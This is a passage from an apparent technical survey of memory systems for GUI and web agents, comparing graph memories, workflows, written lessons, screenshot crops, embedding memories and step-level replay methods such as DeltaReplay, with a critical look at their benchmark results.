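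*KG-RAG* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) searches the graph before any user makes a request. An automated testing tool clicks through the app and records the transitions. A vision model then predicts what users might want on each screen, and a language model divides each predicted request into milestones. A breadth-first search extends paths through the graph, while the language model estimates how many milestones each path completes and the program drops paths with low estimates. The system stores each remaining path under the request it fulfils. For example, the path to the privacy policy in the reading app Tomato Novel is My Profile > Settings > About Tomato > Privacy Policy. During a task, the system retrieves paths by comparing embeddings, as in a flat memory, but the stored paths can combine moves from different parts of the exploration.

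*UI-KOBE* (Chai, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines each node by its function, so all pages of search results share one node whatever the query. Each edge is a single action with a description of its effect. An edge can lead back to the same page, for example when the action switches a setting on. A specific action such as "Type Starbucks" becomes a template for entering any query. During a task, the agent identifies its current node and then chooses a recorded action, proposes its own, or declares the task finished. The aim is to let small models, which could run on the phone, make a series of local choices instead of planning a whole task.

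Qin, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Agentic Memory for GUI Agent*, instead extract a complete path before the agent acts. Pages and actions are both nodes in their graph, and sequences of actions that often occur together become a single larger action. To compare actions, they ask how likely the agent would be to succeed if it took an action a on page s and then chose at random:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1 / |A(s′)|) Σ Q(s′, a′)

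Here s′ is the page that follows, A(s′) is the set of actions recorded there, and the sum is over those actions. The term r is 1 if the action completes the task and 0 if not. When the task is to return an item, tapping "Return" on the Order details page has a value of 1 and tapping "Track" has a value of 0. Opening an order from the Orders page therefore has a value of (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. A tap that leads only to dead ends has a value of 0, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest value will reach the form.

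In practice, the page that satisfies a request isn't known in advance, so a small trained model estimates the values, and a tree search tries out paths in the graph, returning more often to promising ones. On AndroidWorld, raising the number of search rounds from 10 to 30 added 10 points to the success rate, going from 30 to 50 added six, and going from 50 to 100 added only 0.7. After the search, GPT-4o filters the best paths and fills in details such as names, and a 2-billion-parameter model, UI-TARS-2B, carries out the plan. A path fails if one of its edges is wrong or the app has changed, so Qin and colleagues' guarantee that paths stay on valid transitions holds only when the graph matches the app.

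In *Subgoal-aware Memory Graph for GUI Agent* (Luo, Beechey and colleagues, 2026), a model divides each run into subgoals that are larger than a single action but smaller than a whole task, such as opening the search bar and submitting a query. Each node in the graph is a group of screenshots whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. Each edge is a subgoal, stored with what the agent did, how the screen changed and whether the attempt succeeded. At each step, the agent finds the node closest to its current screen and sees everything that earlier runs tried from there, including what didn't work.

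| System | Node | Edge | Test | Success without memory | Success with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-explorer | None | None (separate notes on what controls do) | SPA-Bench, hardest English single-app tasks | 41.5% | 53.7% |
| KG-RAG, added to MobileAgent-v2 | Screen | Recorded action | Tasks on HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system | 41.9% | 55.4% |
| KG-RAG, added to UI-TARS | Screen | Recorded action | Same | 61.4% | 70.9% |
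| Subgoal graph | Group of similar screenshots | Subgoal and its outcome | 13 SPA-Bench tasks | 34.2% | 45.3% |
| UI-KOBE, 4-billion-parameter model | Page with one function | One action and its effect | AndroidWorld | 58.6% | 70.7% |
| Executable Agentic Memory | Page or action | Link between a page and an action | AndroidWorld | 6.9% | 52.6% |

The last two rows overstate the effect of memory. UI-KOBE is compared with the bare model, which lacks not only its memory but also its notes on task progress and its separate planner for unfamiliar pages. PG-Agent's ablation shows how much such additions can contribute. The same caution applies to UI-KOBE's larger gain on A3, a test with live apps, where the same small model rose from 26% to 61%. The 6.9% in the final row is UI-TARS-2B's score alone, without GPT-4o's plan. GPT-4o scored 34.5% by itself, so much of the gain may come from adding a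 stronger model.

The results for GUI-explorer, KG-RAG and the subgoal graph are better evidence, because each compares the same agent with and without its memory. The gains are about 10 to 14 points, which suggests that knowledge gathered beforehand helps. GUI-explorer improved this much without a graph. Its notes also gave a smaller gain of 4.3 points when they came from exploring the apps of a different benchmark.

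Only Luo and colleagues tested the links themselves. When they stored the same kind of subgoals in a flat list, success fell to 30.8%, below the 34.2% without memory. Graphs with single actions on the edges scored 38.5%, and graphs with whole tasks on the edges scored 36.8%. This is the most direct support for linking pages, but it rests on 13 tasks. The percentages fit 117 attempts for each setup, or nine per task, with 40 successes without memory, 36 with the flat list and 53 with the subgoal graph. A difference of 17 attempts could come from two tasks. Luo and colleagues also don't report which tasks the stored runs came from, so it is hard to tell how closely the memory matched the test.

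### Merging the wrong pages

Every graph depends on recognising when two screens show the same page. Suppose two different pages each have two ways in and two ways out, which gives 4 + 4 = 8 routes through them. If the program merges the pages by mistake, the graph contains 4 × 4 = 16 routes, half of which don't exist in the application. Storing one page as two can hide real routes. A page with four ways in and four ways out has 16 routes through it, but the graph contains only eight of them if the program splits the ways in and out evenly between two copies.

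Appearance doesn't reliably show whether two screens are the same page. In a travel app, the page for choosing a departure point may look almost the same as the page for choosing a destination, while two profile pages can show different people and still work identically. MobileGPT therefore checks whether a screen contains the controls needed for all the subtasks of a stored page. On 269 screens, it wrongly merged different pages three times and never missed a match. An older method based on text made 38 wrong merges and missed 14 matches, and one based on images made 57 wrong merges and missed 28 matches.

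Using a model to compare pages can still produce matching errors. Chai and colleagues found duplicates even after a model had audited their graphs, because some page descriptions included details that change from one visit to the next. Luo and colleagues expect their image comparison to be less reliable on screens that change constantly, such as video players. Raising the similarity threshold reduces false merges but leaves more duplicates.

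The agent has to solve the same problem again during a task, when it looks for its current page in the graph. UI-KOBE first matched pages by their written descriptions, but this was unstable because the GPT model that built the graph and the Qwen model that used it described the same screen differently. Comparing screenshots and then having the model check the result worked better.

### Missing and incorrect edges

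Exploration time is limited, so the graph can miss pages. For MobileGPT, a program that clicked at random for 10 to 15 minutes per app found 104 of the 116 pages that the tasks needed, or about 90%. Longer routes are more likely to include a missing page. If each page had an independent 90% chance of being in the graph, a five-page route would be complete only about 59% of the time.

When an edge is missing, the agent has to work out the step itself, and the small models that most need the graph are the worst at this. In one failure that Chai and colleagues examined, the recorded actions didn't include the one the task required. The 4-billion-parameter model chose the wrong step and landed on the wrong page, which led to further errors. The two larger models got past the missing step and returned to the graph.

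An incorrect edge can be harder to notice. During exploration, UI-KOBE's planner may choose one button while the model that performs the tap hits the one next to it. The graph then records the resulting page as the result of tapping the intended button. An audit may not catch this, because the two pages and the move between them still look plausible.

### What it costs to build and repair

UI-KOBE explores each app for 300 steps and builds a graph with an average of 54 nodes and 226 edges. This costs $6.20 per app and takes 3.2 or 6.4 hours (the paper gives both figures). At MapAgent's rate of about four cents per step, the same money would pay for roughly 15 ten-step tasks. The expense makes sense for an app that people use every day, but probably not for one that a user opens once. MobileGPT's exploration was cheaper, at $10.78 in total.

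Guan and colleagues measured how the benefit of memory grows with exploration time in the social media app Weibo. Their agent completed 40% of the tasks without memory, 50% after one hour of exploration, 60% after two and 70% after four. The success rate was no higher after eight hours, though the average number of steps per task fell from 4.5 to 3.75. All the scores are multiples of ten, so the test may have had only ten tasks. Each improvement would then be a single task, so the levelling-off at four hours is a rough guide at best.

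An explorer spends some of its time returning to pages to try their other buttons. In *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026), if pressing "back" leads to an unexpected screen, the explorer records that move as another edge. It then replays a known route to the intended page, and restarts the app only if it has no such route. It also skips advertisements and takes only a few actions on long lists of similar items. *GUI-Xplore* (2025) builds its graph without live exploration, by extracting the pages and transitions from a video of an earlier exploration.

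A graph can be easier to repair after an app update than a set of separate paths. If the Orders button moves, every stored path that uses it is out of date, whereas a graph may need only one new edge. Until someone replaces the old edge, however, every route through it fails, including routes that no earlier run took.

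## Storing lessons, image crops or embeddings

Page records and graphs mainly preserve routes, but a developer can also keep a general lesson, a picture of one button or a few embeddings (lists of numbers) from the same run. Suppose a user asks a phone agent to archive a chat called "Trip to Rome". The agent opens the three-dot menu, finds no archive option and goes back. It then presses and holds the chat until a row of icons appears, and taps the archive icon.

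| Form | What it might keep from this run | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | To archive {chat}, press and hold {chat}, then tap the archive icon | The failed attempt and the look of the icon |
| Lesson | If the menu lacks a command for an item, press and hold the item | The fact that this app has an archive icon |
| Image crop | A picture of the row of icons | The agent's reasons and the rest of the screen |
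| Embedding | Eight lists of numbers computed from the whole run | Hard to say, because people can't read the numbers |

The lesson could help in many other apps, while the workflow helps only where archiving works the same way. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) argues for this kind of abstraction because raw runs contain noise and details of the old task. But the more general a lesson is, the less it helps an agent find functions in a particular application.

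### Workflows and page notes

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, have a model extract routines, or workflows, that are likely to recur. From "Buy dry cat food on Amazon and deliver to my address", it would extract "search for a product on Amazon" and replace the cat food with "{product-name}". Each step has a short description of the screen, the reasoning behind the action, and the action itself. Later workflows can build on earlier ones. On a map website, the agent first learned to find a place by its name and then to look up the place's zip code by extending that workflow.

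The agent can start with an empty memory. After each task, a model judges whether the run succeeded and, if it did, turns it into workflows for later tasks. Wang and colleagues tested this on WebArena, a set of 812 live tasks on five websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. With GPT-4, the agent completed 35.5%. The paper's headline 51% improvement is relative to the 23.5% scored by BrowserGym, an agent that also received the pages' HTML. Given the same input as the workflow agent, BrowserGym scored 15.0%, though its scores on the five sites average about 19%, so the total may be a misprint. The gain over the same agent without memory was therefore roughly 16 to 20 points, depending on which figure is right.

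WebArena suits this kind of memory because up to five tasks share each template, so a workflow from the first may solve the rest. On a subset with only one task per template, where the agent also had fewer tasks to learn from, the success rate still rose from 20.5% to 33.2%.

Most of the benefit probably came from having relevant successful runs at all, and abstracting them seems to have added little. A simple program that stored successful action sequences without splitting them up or inserting blanks scored 35.6% on WebArena, as good as the model-written workflows. On new tasks in Mind2Web, the model-written workflows had a step success rate of 45.1%, against 43.4% for the program's.

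In *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2025) store two kinds of notes. A "skill" resembles a workflow, and a "dynamics" note resembles a page record. The dynamics note summarizes the page and its possible uses, but gives the page's web address instead of an action path. Before each task, a model reads all the notes and picks up to five of each kind.

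One task was to post a question about games consoles in a suitable forum. The agent without memory clicked "Wiki", while the agent with memory went straight to the address of the forum list. Opening a page by its address avoids mistakes in intermediate steps, but many pages in phone and desktop applications don't have an address.

On WebArena, GPT-4o completed 24.3% of tasks without memory and 33.2% when it learned from its own runs during the test. It completed 36.7% when it started with notes from human demonstrations and then kept learning, which used about 17% more input. On the forum tasks, the agent completed 37.7% with both skills and page notes, 35.1% with only skills, 33.3% with only page notes, and 22.8% with neither. Either kind of note alone therefore provided most of the gain. The percentages are consistent with 114 tasks, which would mean that adding the second kind gained only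 three to five more tasks.

With memory, the agent also failed at some tasks it could solve before. Liu and colleagues found that it still solved 93% of the types of forum task it could solve without memory, and that the newly solved types amounted to another 41%.

### Lessons from successes and failures

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores more general advice. Each record has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. After each run, a model judges whether the run succeeded, then extracts strategies from successes and warnings from failures. One record, on finding information about a particular user, began as advice to look for navigation links. Later versions added checking the user's identifier and using search filters so that nothing was missed.

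The researchers compared these lessons with whole runs and workflows on the same models, using 684 WebArena tasks (they left out the map site).

| Model | No memory | Whole runs | Workflows | Lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

Lessons added between 4.6 and 8.3 points. Treating the runs as independent samples gives a margin of about 5.3 points, so the two Gemini gains are clearer than Claude's. Workflows had added at least 16 points to GPT-4, but here they added at most 3.6 and made Claude slightly worse. The newer models may already handle the common routines without stored workflows. Ouyang and colleagues may also have tuned their own method more carefully than the ones they compared it with.

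Lessons also helped in Mind2Web's new domains, where retrieving whole runs barely helps. Step success rose from 31.9% to 36.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 35.0% to 38.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent started with an empty memory and added lessons during the test, so after the first few tasks it had lessons from those domains. The result is therefore not evidence that lessons from one domain help in another.

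*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) gives more direct evidence, from coding. An agent that retrieved a raw run from a different kind of task copied its exact commands and caused an error. When it retrieved a general insight instead, it inspected the code and adapted it. This may not carry over to GUI agents, because a coding agent can usually read the files it needs to change, but a GUI agent can't see a menu it hasn't opened.

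The evidence on learning from failures is mixed. On 187 shopping tasks, adding failed runs raised Ouyang and colleagues' system from 46.5% to 49.7%, a gain of six tasks, but lowered the workflow agent from 44.4% to 42.2%. Liu and colleagues' agent also did better when it learned only from runs that had truly succeeded (33.5% against 31.4%). The results probably differ because Ouyang and colleagues' system searches failed runs for mistakes to avoid, while the other two extract routines from them as if they had succeeded.

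A wrong verdict could turn a mistake into a recommended strategy. The judge assessed 72.7% of the shopping runs correctly, and when the researchers simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, the success rate hardly changed. They conclude that the method tolerates errors in judging, but the test probably understates the risk because the simulated judges made mistakes at random. A real judge is more likely to approve failures that look convincing, and may do so repeatedly.

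In the IBM report *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) sort lessons by how the run went. The examples below are from online shopping.

| Kind of tip | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A run without mistakes | Check the basket, address and payment method before checkout |
| Recovery | A run that corrected an error | If checkout fails for lack of a payment method, add one before retrying |
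| Optimisation | A success with wasted steps | Empty the basket with one command instead of removing each item |

Each tip includes steps, a condition for using it and a link to the run it came from, so a developer can trace bad advice to its source. The system splits runs into subtasks such as logging in, groups similar subtasks from different apps and merges duplicate tips.

Fang and colleagues tested the tips on AppWorld's simulated apps. On new tasks, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 69.6% to 73.2%. AppWorld groups tasks into scenarios, each with about three variants of one request. The share of scenarios in which the agent completed every variant rose from 50.0% to 64.3%.

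The percentages are consistent with 168 tasks in 56 scenarios. On that basis, the agent with tips solved six more tasks than the agent without memory and completed eight more scenarios. The gain in scenarios could be larger because only 15 of its successes were in partly completed scenarios, compared with 33 for the agent without memory. The agent with tips more often solved either all the variants of a scenario or none, which makes it easier for a user to predict. On the 21 hardest scenarios, the reported 149% improvement is a rise from four completed to ten.

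How the agent selected tips also mattered. When it used only tips from the three most similar earlier tasks, it completed 66.7% of tasks, fewer than without memory. Agents in AppWorld use APIs instead of screens, so these results don't show whether tips help an agent find a button. The tip "Use the command that empties the basket" is enough for an agent using an API, but an agent using a screen would still have to find the command.

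### Four kinds of failure

Text can describe an icon but can't show it. Choi and colleagues studied what happens when an agent retrieves screenshots instead, using GPT-5.4-mini on 316 OSWorld tasks. They distinguish four types of failure:

- Cognitive failure: the agent misunderstands the task, chooses the wrong next step or assumes that a failed action worked.
- Visual state misunderstanding: it misreads the screen, for example by believing that an image is selected when a text box is.
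- Hidden operation blindness: it doesn't find a command that is out of sight, such as one in a closed menu or one that needs a keyboard shortcut.
- Grounding error: it intends to click the right target but misses.

An LLM assigned these labels after examining the agent's reasoning, actions and screens. Choi and colleagues don't report checking them against human labels, so the exact rates may be inaccurate. A failed task could receive several labels, and the percentages below are shares of all tasks.

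| | No memory | Full screens | Crops | Full method (AGMem) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 18.3% | 20.4% | 25.8% | 27.2% |
| Cognitive failure | 82.6% | 75.0% | 72.4% | 67.1% |
| Misread screen | 73.1% | 69.6% | 68.3% | 32.3% |
| Missed hidden operation | 67.1% | 78.8% | 60.3% | 52.5% |
| Misplaced click | 27.5% | 36.1% | 32.1% | 22.5% |

Full screenshots made the agent better at understanding the task and the screen, but worse at finding hidden commands and clicking accurately. Choi and colleagues explain that a full screenshot gives useful context but also a lot of irrelevant detail. On a 1920 × 1080 screen, a 30 × 30 pixel icon takes up about 0.04% of the image, and the model has to notice it among everything else in the old screenshots. In the paper's Impress example, the agent with full screenshots chose the correct icon but clicked in the wrong place.

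The results with crops favour Choi and colleagues' account over another possible explanation, which is that an agent that no longer fails at planning gets further into the task and has more chances to miss a menu or a button. Crops reduced cognitive failures slightly more than full screens did, yet the agent missed hidden operations less often than it did without memory. It also misplaced clicks less often than with full screens, though still more often than without memory.

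Full screens changed the kinds of errors the agent made more than its success rate. The agent missed hidden operations in about 37 more tasks, but its success rate still rose by two points, or about seven tasks. Most of the new errors must therefore have occurred in tasks that the agent would have failed anyway.

### Crops and examples of recovery

Choi and colleagues' remedy, AGMem (Action-Grounded Visual Memory), stores the part of the screen that an action changed. A program compares, pixel by pixel, the screenshots taken before and after the action, filters out noise and draws the smallest rectangle around the changes. It then enlarges the rectangle to the edges of the panel, window or dialog that contains it. If nothing changed, it keeps the whole screen.

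The crop comes from the screen after the action, so it doesn't always show the control that the agent used. Clicking a sidebar icon changes the sidebar, so the crop may well include the icon. But if a menu command opens a dialog in the middle of the screen, the crop could show only the dialog. The record also contains the action and the name of the subtask, which may supply the missing information.

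AGMem also limits the search to steps from a small group of earlier runs. Before the agent acts, a model divides the task into subtasks, and the agent selects runs that together cover them. At each step, the agent compares its current subtask and latest crop with the ones stored from those runs, giving text and image equal weight, and retrieves the five closest steps.

The last component is a separate memory of mistakes and their corrections. A checker model reviews each proposed action before the agent performs it. If the agent seems to be failing, the checker blocks the action and retrieves examples of recovery from the same type of failure. In one VLC task, which was to play a video from a web address, the agent opened the right dialog, missed the Play button and treated the task as finished. The recovery examples led it to reopen the dialog with Ctrl+N, and it completed the task.

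Cropping accounts for 5.4 points of AGMem's 6.8-point advantage over full screens. Choi and colleagues credit the rest to the narrower search, but the full method also adds the checker and the recovery memory, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these three changes. From the crop version to the full method, the "misread screen" label disappeared from over 100 tasks, but only about four more tasks succeeded. Either other problems still made those tasks fail, or the labels are less reliable than they look.

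On WebForge, a set of web tasks, the agent completed one task out of 50 (2.0%) whether it had no memory, full screens or AGMem. Without memory, it misplaced clicks in 70% of the tasks and missed hidden operations in only 8%, so knowing better where to find operations was of little use.

AGMem follows fixed rules for what to crop and retrieve. *MementoGUI* (2026) instead trains a separate controller to decide which parts of the current run to keep or compress and which earlier runs to retrieve, leaving the main model unchanged. In its tests, local image details and learned selection of earlier runs each improved results, and combining them improved results further. SwitchMem, the system in *Learning How to Remember*, chooses between a text record and an image at every step. This seems sensible, because a sentence is enough for "open Settings" but a picture may be better for an unlabelled icon.

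### Runs as embeddings

In the systems so far, embeddings only help an agent find a record. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Design Space for Scaling Continuous Memory in Multimodal Computer-Use Agents*, make embeddings the record itself. Before a language model processes a prompt, it converts every piece of text into an embedding, also called a vector. Their method, CoMEM, produces vectors of the same kind directly from a run and places them in front of the prompt's own:

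m = [E(τ₁), E(τ₂), …, E(τ_k)]

Here τ₁ to τ_k are the retrieved runs, and E is the encoder, which reads all the screenshots and actions of a run and returns eight vectors, regardless of the run's length. A run can take up more than 15,000 tokens as ordinary input. With k = 10, the full runs could take up 150,000 tokens, while CoMEM uses 80 vectors.

The encoder needs training to select what to keep. Wu and colleagues trained 1.2% of its parameters on about 1,500 runs and left the agent's main model unchanged. Training took less than 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The method needs access to the layer where vectors enter the model, so it suits open models better than commercial ones that accept only text and images.

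On nine groups of web tasks, memory raised the average success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 12.5% to 31.9%, compared with 17.5% for written lessons in the style of ReasoningBank and 13.1% for workflows. This model is an unusually favourable case because its success rate without memory was well below even that of the 2-billion-parameter model (20.4%). The other four models gained between 4.7 and 11.4 points.

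Wu and colleagues also claim that performance keeps rising with the size of the memory, at least over the range they tested. They describe the trend with the formula

success rate = a + b log M

where M is the number of stored runs, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. On Google Maps tasks, success rose from 31.7% with 500 runs to 53.7% with 10,000. That is about five points for every doubling, so each further gain needs twice as many runs as the last. Runs are cheap, however. The researchers collected 188,451 of them automatically for $1,972, or about one cent each. A weaker point is the size of the test, since the two percentages fit 13 and 22 successes out of 41 tasks.

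Retrieving more runs at once, up to 50, also helped. Using more vectors per run didn't always help, and the 32-billion-parameter model did best with only four.

It is less clear what the agent learns from the vectors. The largest gains came on tasks that follow a common pattern of searching, filtering and choosing, such as finding a course on Coursera (2.4% to 35.7%). Replacing two of the ten retrieved runs with unrelated ones did little harm, and Wu and colleagues suggest that even unrelated runs contain useful patterns. If so, the agent may mainly be learning general habits. Replacing all ten would better test whether it also learns facts about a particular application.

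The results on OSWorld suggest the same. Memory raised the overall score of Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model, from 18.1% to 20.9%, but lowered its score on office tasks from 14.6% to 12.1%, including a drop from 19.0% to 10.4% in Impress. Wu and colleagues describe these tasks as short, rigid menu sequences with little to transfer from one to another. An agent needs the exact menu for such tasks, and compression may have lost it. But written lessons also lowered the office score, to 11.2%, so the problem may instead be that the memory lacked suitable runs.

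*Mem-W* (2026) similarly compresses segments of runs into fixed-size blocks of vectors. On four web and mobile tests, it scored up to 30 points higher than other agents and memory designs.

A developer who stores only vectors loses several practical advantages of text. If a menu moves, nobody can find and correct the outdated reference in a list of numbers. Nobody can see whether the vectors still contain a customer's address either, so private data has to be filtered out before encoding. The vectors are also made for a particular model, and a developer who replaces it will probably have to train a new encoder and process every run again. Keeping the original runs makes reprocessing and corrections possible, but it also means storing any private data they contain.

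Vectors also make failures harder to investigate. Guo and colleagues point out that a success rate alone may not show whether an error occurred when the agent stored a record, retrieved it or chose an action. With a written record, a developer can read what the agent retrieved and see whether the route was wrong. With CoMEM, the developer can look up which runs the agent retrieved, but can't tell which parts of them the eight vectors preserved.

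## When to follow, adapt or ignore a retrieved record

A retrieved record rarely fits the new task exactly. Suppose an agent's memory holds a run that added a $12 lunch to an expenses app and then deleted an older entry. The user now wants to add a $30 taxi ride. The agent can repeat the tap on the "+" button and adapt the step that typed "Lunch" by typing "Taxi" instead. But it should ignore the deletion, which has nothing to do with the new request. Judging each step separately lets the agent reuse the steps that still apply without deleting another entry.

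*DeltaReplay* (October 2026) describes these situations with two properties of a recorded step e. Its applicability, ρ(e), is 1 if the step would advance the current task on the current screen, and 0 if not. Its executability, μ(e), is the action on the current screen that does exactly what the recorded step did. If no such action exists, or if the action would enter values from the old task, μ(e) is ⊥ ("none").

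| Situation | Condition | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Executable as recorded | ρ(e) = 1, μ(e) ≠ ⊥ | Replay |
| Useful after changing a value or target | ρ(e) = 1, μ(e) = ⊥ | Re-ground |
| Inapplicable | ρ(e) = 0 | Discard |

To replay a recorded step, the program performs its action without asking the model. Re-grounding replaces the step's old target or values with ones that fit the current screen and task. If the program discards the step, the base agent chooses an action as if it had no memory. The agent can't directly observe whether a step fits the current screen or whether it fits the current task, so it has to estimate both.

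Many systems, such as Synapse and ReasoningBank, put the record in the prompt and let the model decide how to use it. The model can then adapt the record in ways no programmer foresaw. But it has to reason through every step, even one it could have repeated, and nothing stops it from copying a record that doesn't apply.

### Shortcuts with conditions

*Mobile-Agent-E* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines prompting with replay. After each task, a model writes tips and shortcuts. Tips are general advice added to later prompts, and shortcuts are sequences of actions that the agent can run as a single action. For example, one shortcut taps a text box, types a given text and presses Enter. Before running it, the agent must check its precondition, which is that the screen shows an empty text box.

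The researchers tested this on 25 long phone tasks, most of which involved several apps. People scored each run by the share of written criteria it met. Learning from earlier tasks raised the score from 75.1% to 86.9% with GPT-4o and from 75.5% to 83.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 70.9% to 71.2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The conditions were favourable, because each group of five tasks shared a theme and the model writing the tips and shortcuts was given the upcoming requests. *PSPA-Bench* (2026), a later test of personalised phone tasks, also found that Mobile-Agent-E gained more from experience than the other agents it compared, though it took a lot of resources to run.

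Preconditions did not prevent every misuse. In one run, the agent opened the phone's app switcher and called a search shortcut before entering the Walmart app, so there was no search bar to use. Some shortcuts were themselves faulty. One meant to switch apps and search left out the tap that opens the app. Another, for creating a note, uses fixed screen coordinates for the "add" button, so it would probably miss the button on a phone with a different layout.

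*AppAgentX* (Jiang, Zhuang et al., 2025) also stores shortcuts. It compares the controls on the screen with stored images of controls. If a matching control belongs to a shortcut, GPT-4o decides whether the shortcut suits the task and, if so, fills in its arguments. If the shortcut doesn't suit the task, or fails, the agent returns to single taps and typing.

On the AppAgent benchmark, shortcuts reduced the average number of steps from 9.1 to 5.7 and the tokens used from 9,260 to 4,940. Both versions had the same memory of pages, and the success rate hardly changed (70.8% without shortcuts, 71.4% with them). Replay therefore made the agent more efficient here but not more reliable, much as in MobileGPT's repeated tasks. Such shortcuts work well for routines like searching, where only the query changes. They are less suitable when a middle step must change in a way the shortcut's arguments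 don't cover, because the agent can then only run the whole sequence or reject it.

### Matching the starting screen as well as the goal

Mi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Darwinian Memory*, replay whole subtasks. A planner divides the task into at most five subtasks at a time and writes each one as a precondition (what the screen must show) and a goal. The memory stores the actions that completed the subtask under this description. To score a stored subtask against a new one, the program multiplies two cosine similarities:

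score = cos(new precondition, old precondition) × cos(new goal, old goal)

In an invented example, the agent is in a messaging app and wants to search for a contact. One record has nearly the same goal (0.95) but starts from the phone's home screen (0.40), so it scores 0.38. Another has a slightly different goal (0.85) but starts from a screen similar to the current one (0.90), so it scores 0.77. Searching by goal alone would return the first record, whose opening taps don't apply to the current screen.

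The system occasionally ignores a good match and lets the agent try the subtask afresh. If the new attempt succeeds in fewer steps, it replaces the old record. The system also deletes records that it has seldom used, hasn't used recently or has seen fail. Finally, it blocks plans with a high risk of failure. For a plan with F failures and S successes, it calculates

m = (F + MT) / (F + S + M)

risk = m − √( m(1 − m) / (F + S + M + 1) )

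where T is the failure rate over all plans and M sets how strongly T counts. Subtracting the square root, which is large when there are few observations, gives new plans the benefit of the doubt. With M = 2 and T = 0.3, a plan that has failed once and never succeeded has a risk of 0.28, while a plan with four failures and one success has a risk of 0.49.

On AndroidWorld, this memory raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 41.0% to 66.4%. Three other models gained between 12.4 and 19.0 percentage points. Over repeated rounds of the benchmark, the agent improved and the share of subtasks it replayed rose from about 12% to over 30%, so these gains partly reflect practice on the same kinds of task.

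Mi and colleagues then removed one component at a time. Their paper also gives separate scores for easy, medium and hard tasks, which are consistent with there being 61 easy, 36 medium and 19 hard tasks. The last column combines those scores into an overall rate.

| Version | Reported success | Success implied by the three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 66.4% | 66.0% |
| No memory | 41.0% | 41.0% |
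| No tracking of failures | 40.1% | 44.2% |
| No deletion | 39.2% | 43.5% |
| Fixed risk threshold | 36.6% | 40.0% |
| Retrieval by goal alone | 29.7% | 34.3% |

With retrieval by goal alone, the agent scored 29.7%, 11.3 points lower than without any memory. In the last column of the table, the drop is only about seven points. The columns agree for the full system and the agent without memory but differ by about four points in the other rows, and the paper doesn't explain why. Both figures suggest that replaying a record from the wrong starting point is worse than having no record, but the size of the harm is uncertain.

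### How DeltaReplay handles each step

DeltaReplay decides how to use a retrieved record at each step, rather than for a whole run or subtask. Before the first action, it retrieves records of the same task or the same kind of task. If there are none, it uses records of other tasks in the same app. It then runs the following checks at every step.

1. Match the screen. The program keeps its place in the recorded run and compares the current screen with the recorded one. The embeddings of their visible text must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.60, and their layouts must overlap by at least 0.70. Alternatively, nearly identical text is enough. The overlap is the number of layout features the screens share, divided by the number found on either. If each has ten and they share eight, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67, which is just too low.
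2. If the screen doesn't match, look elsewhere in the record. The program applies stricter thresholds and lists up to eight recorded steps that might come next. A model picks one or rejects them all.
3. Find the recorded target. The program looks for the control with the same role in the layout, so it can still find a button whose number has changed from 23 to 26.
4. Compare the two task descriptions. The program looks for signs that the step belongs to the old task, such as a label with a word that appears only in the old description. Giving an answer and declaring the task complete always count as specific to the old task. If it finds no such sign, it replays the step.
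5. Replace old values. The program lines up the two descriptions word by word and pairs the words that differ. It puts the new words into the typed text or the button's label, then looks for that label on the screen.
6. Otherwise, hand the step to the base agent. This happens if the program can't find the target, can't line up the descriptions or finds several controls with the new label. If the base agent then does what the record would have done next, the program moves its place forward and can replay later steps.

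The paper's example of replacement pairs a record of turning Wi-Fi off with a request to turn it on. The screens in the table are invented.

| Recorded step | What the program finds | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Open Settings | It has no place in the record yet, so a model picks this step | Replay |
| Tap "Network" | The screen and target match, and the label has no old value | Replay without a model call |
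| Tap "Off" | "Off" appears only in the old description | Pair "off" with "on" and tap "On" |
| Declare the task complete | This decision belongs to the old task | Leave it to the base agent |

Replaying the run unchanged would have tapped "Off". Rejecting it would have made the agent find the network page again.

The simple word rules could fail even in the Wi-Fi example. Many phones have one switch instead of separate "On" and "Off" buttons. If its label contains neither word, the program might find nothing to replace and repeat the tap. That works if Wi-Fi is off, but if it is already on, the tap turns it off. DeltaReplay also can't work out values that the user only implies, such as the date meant by "tomorrow", so it leaves those steps to the base agent.

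### Results by coverage

The test used 116 AndroidWorld tasks and a memory of 42 successful runs, all by the base agent with Qwen3.8-Flash. It compared DeltaReplay with two methods that put retrieved material in the prompt. One adds similar recorded steps, and the other, a version of GUI-explorer, adds notes on what actions do. The table gives success rates with Qwen3.8-Flash.

| Closest record in memory | Tasks | Base agent | Records in the prompt | GUI-explorer | DeltaReplay |
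|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | 20 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Same kind of task, other values | 22 | 63.6% | 77.3% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| Only other tasks in the same app | 48 | 39.6% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 41.7% |
| Nothing from the app | 26 | 30.8% | 11.5% | 23.1% | 34.6% |
| All | 116 | 49.1% | 41.4% | 47.4% | 56.9% |

Putting records in the prompt helped when they came from the same kind of task, but it hurt more elsewhere, so the agent did worse overall than without memory. Across the 74 tasks in the third and fourth rows, the agent with records solved 15, while the base agent solved 27. This drop of 16 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, since the margin of error is about 14 points if we treat the runs as independent.

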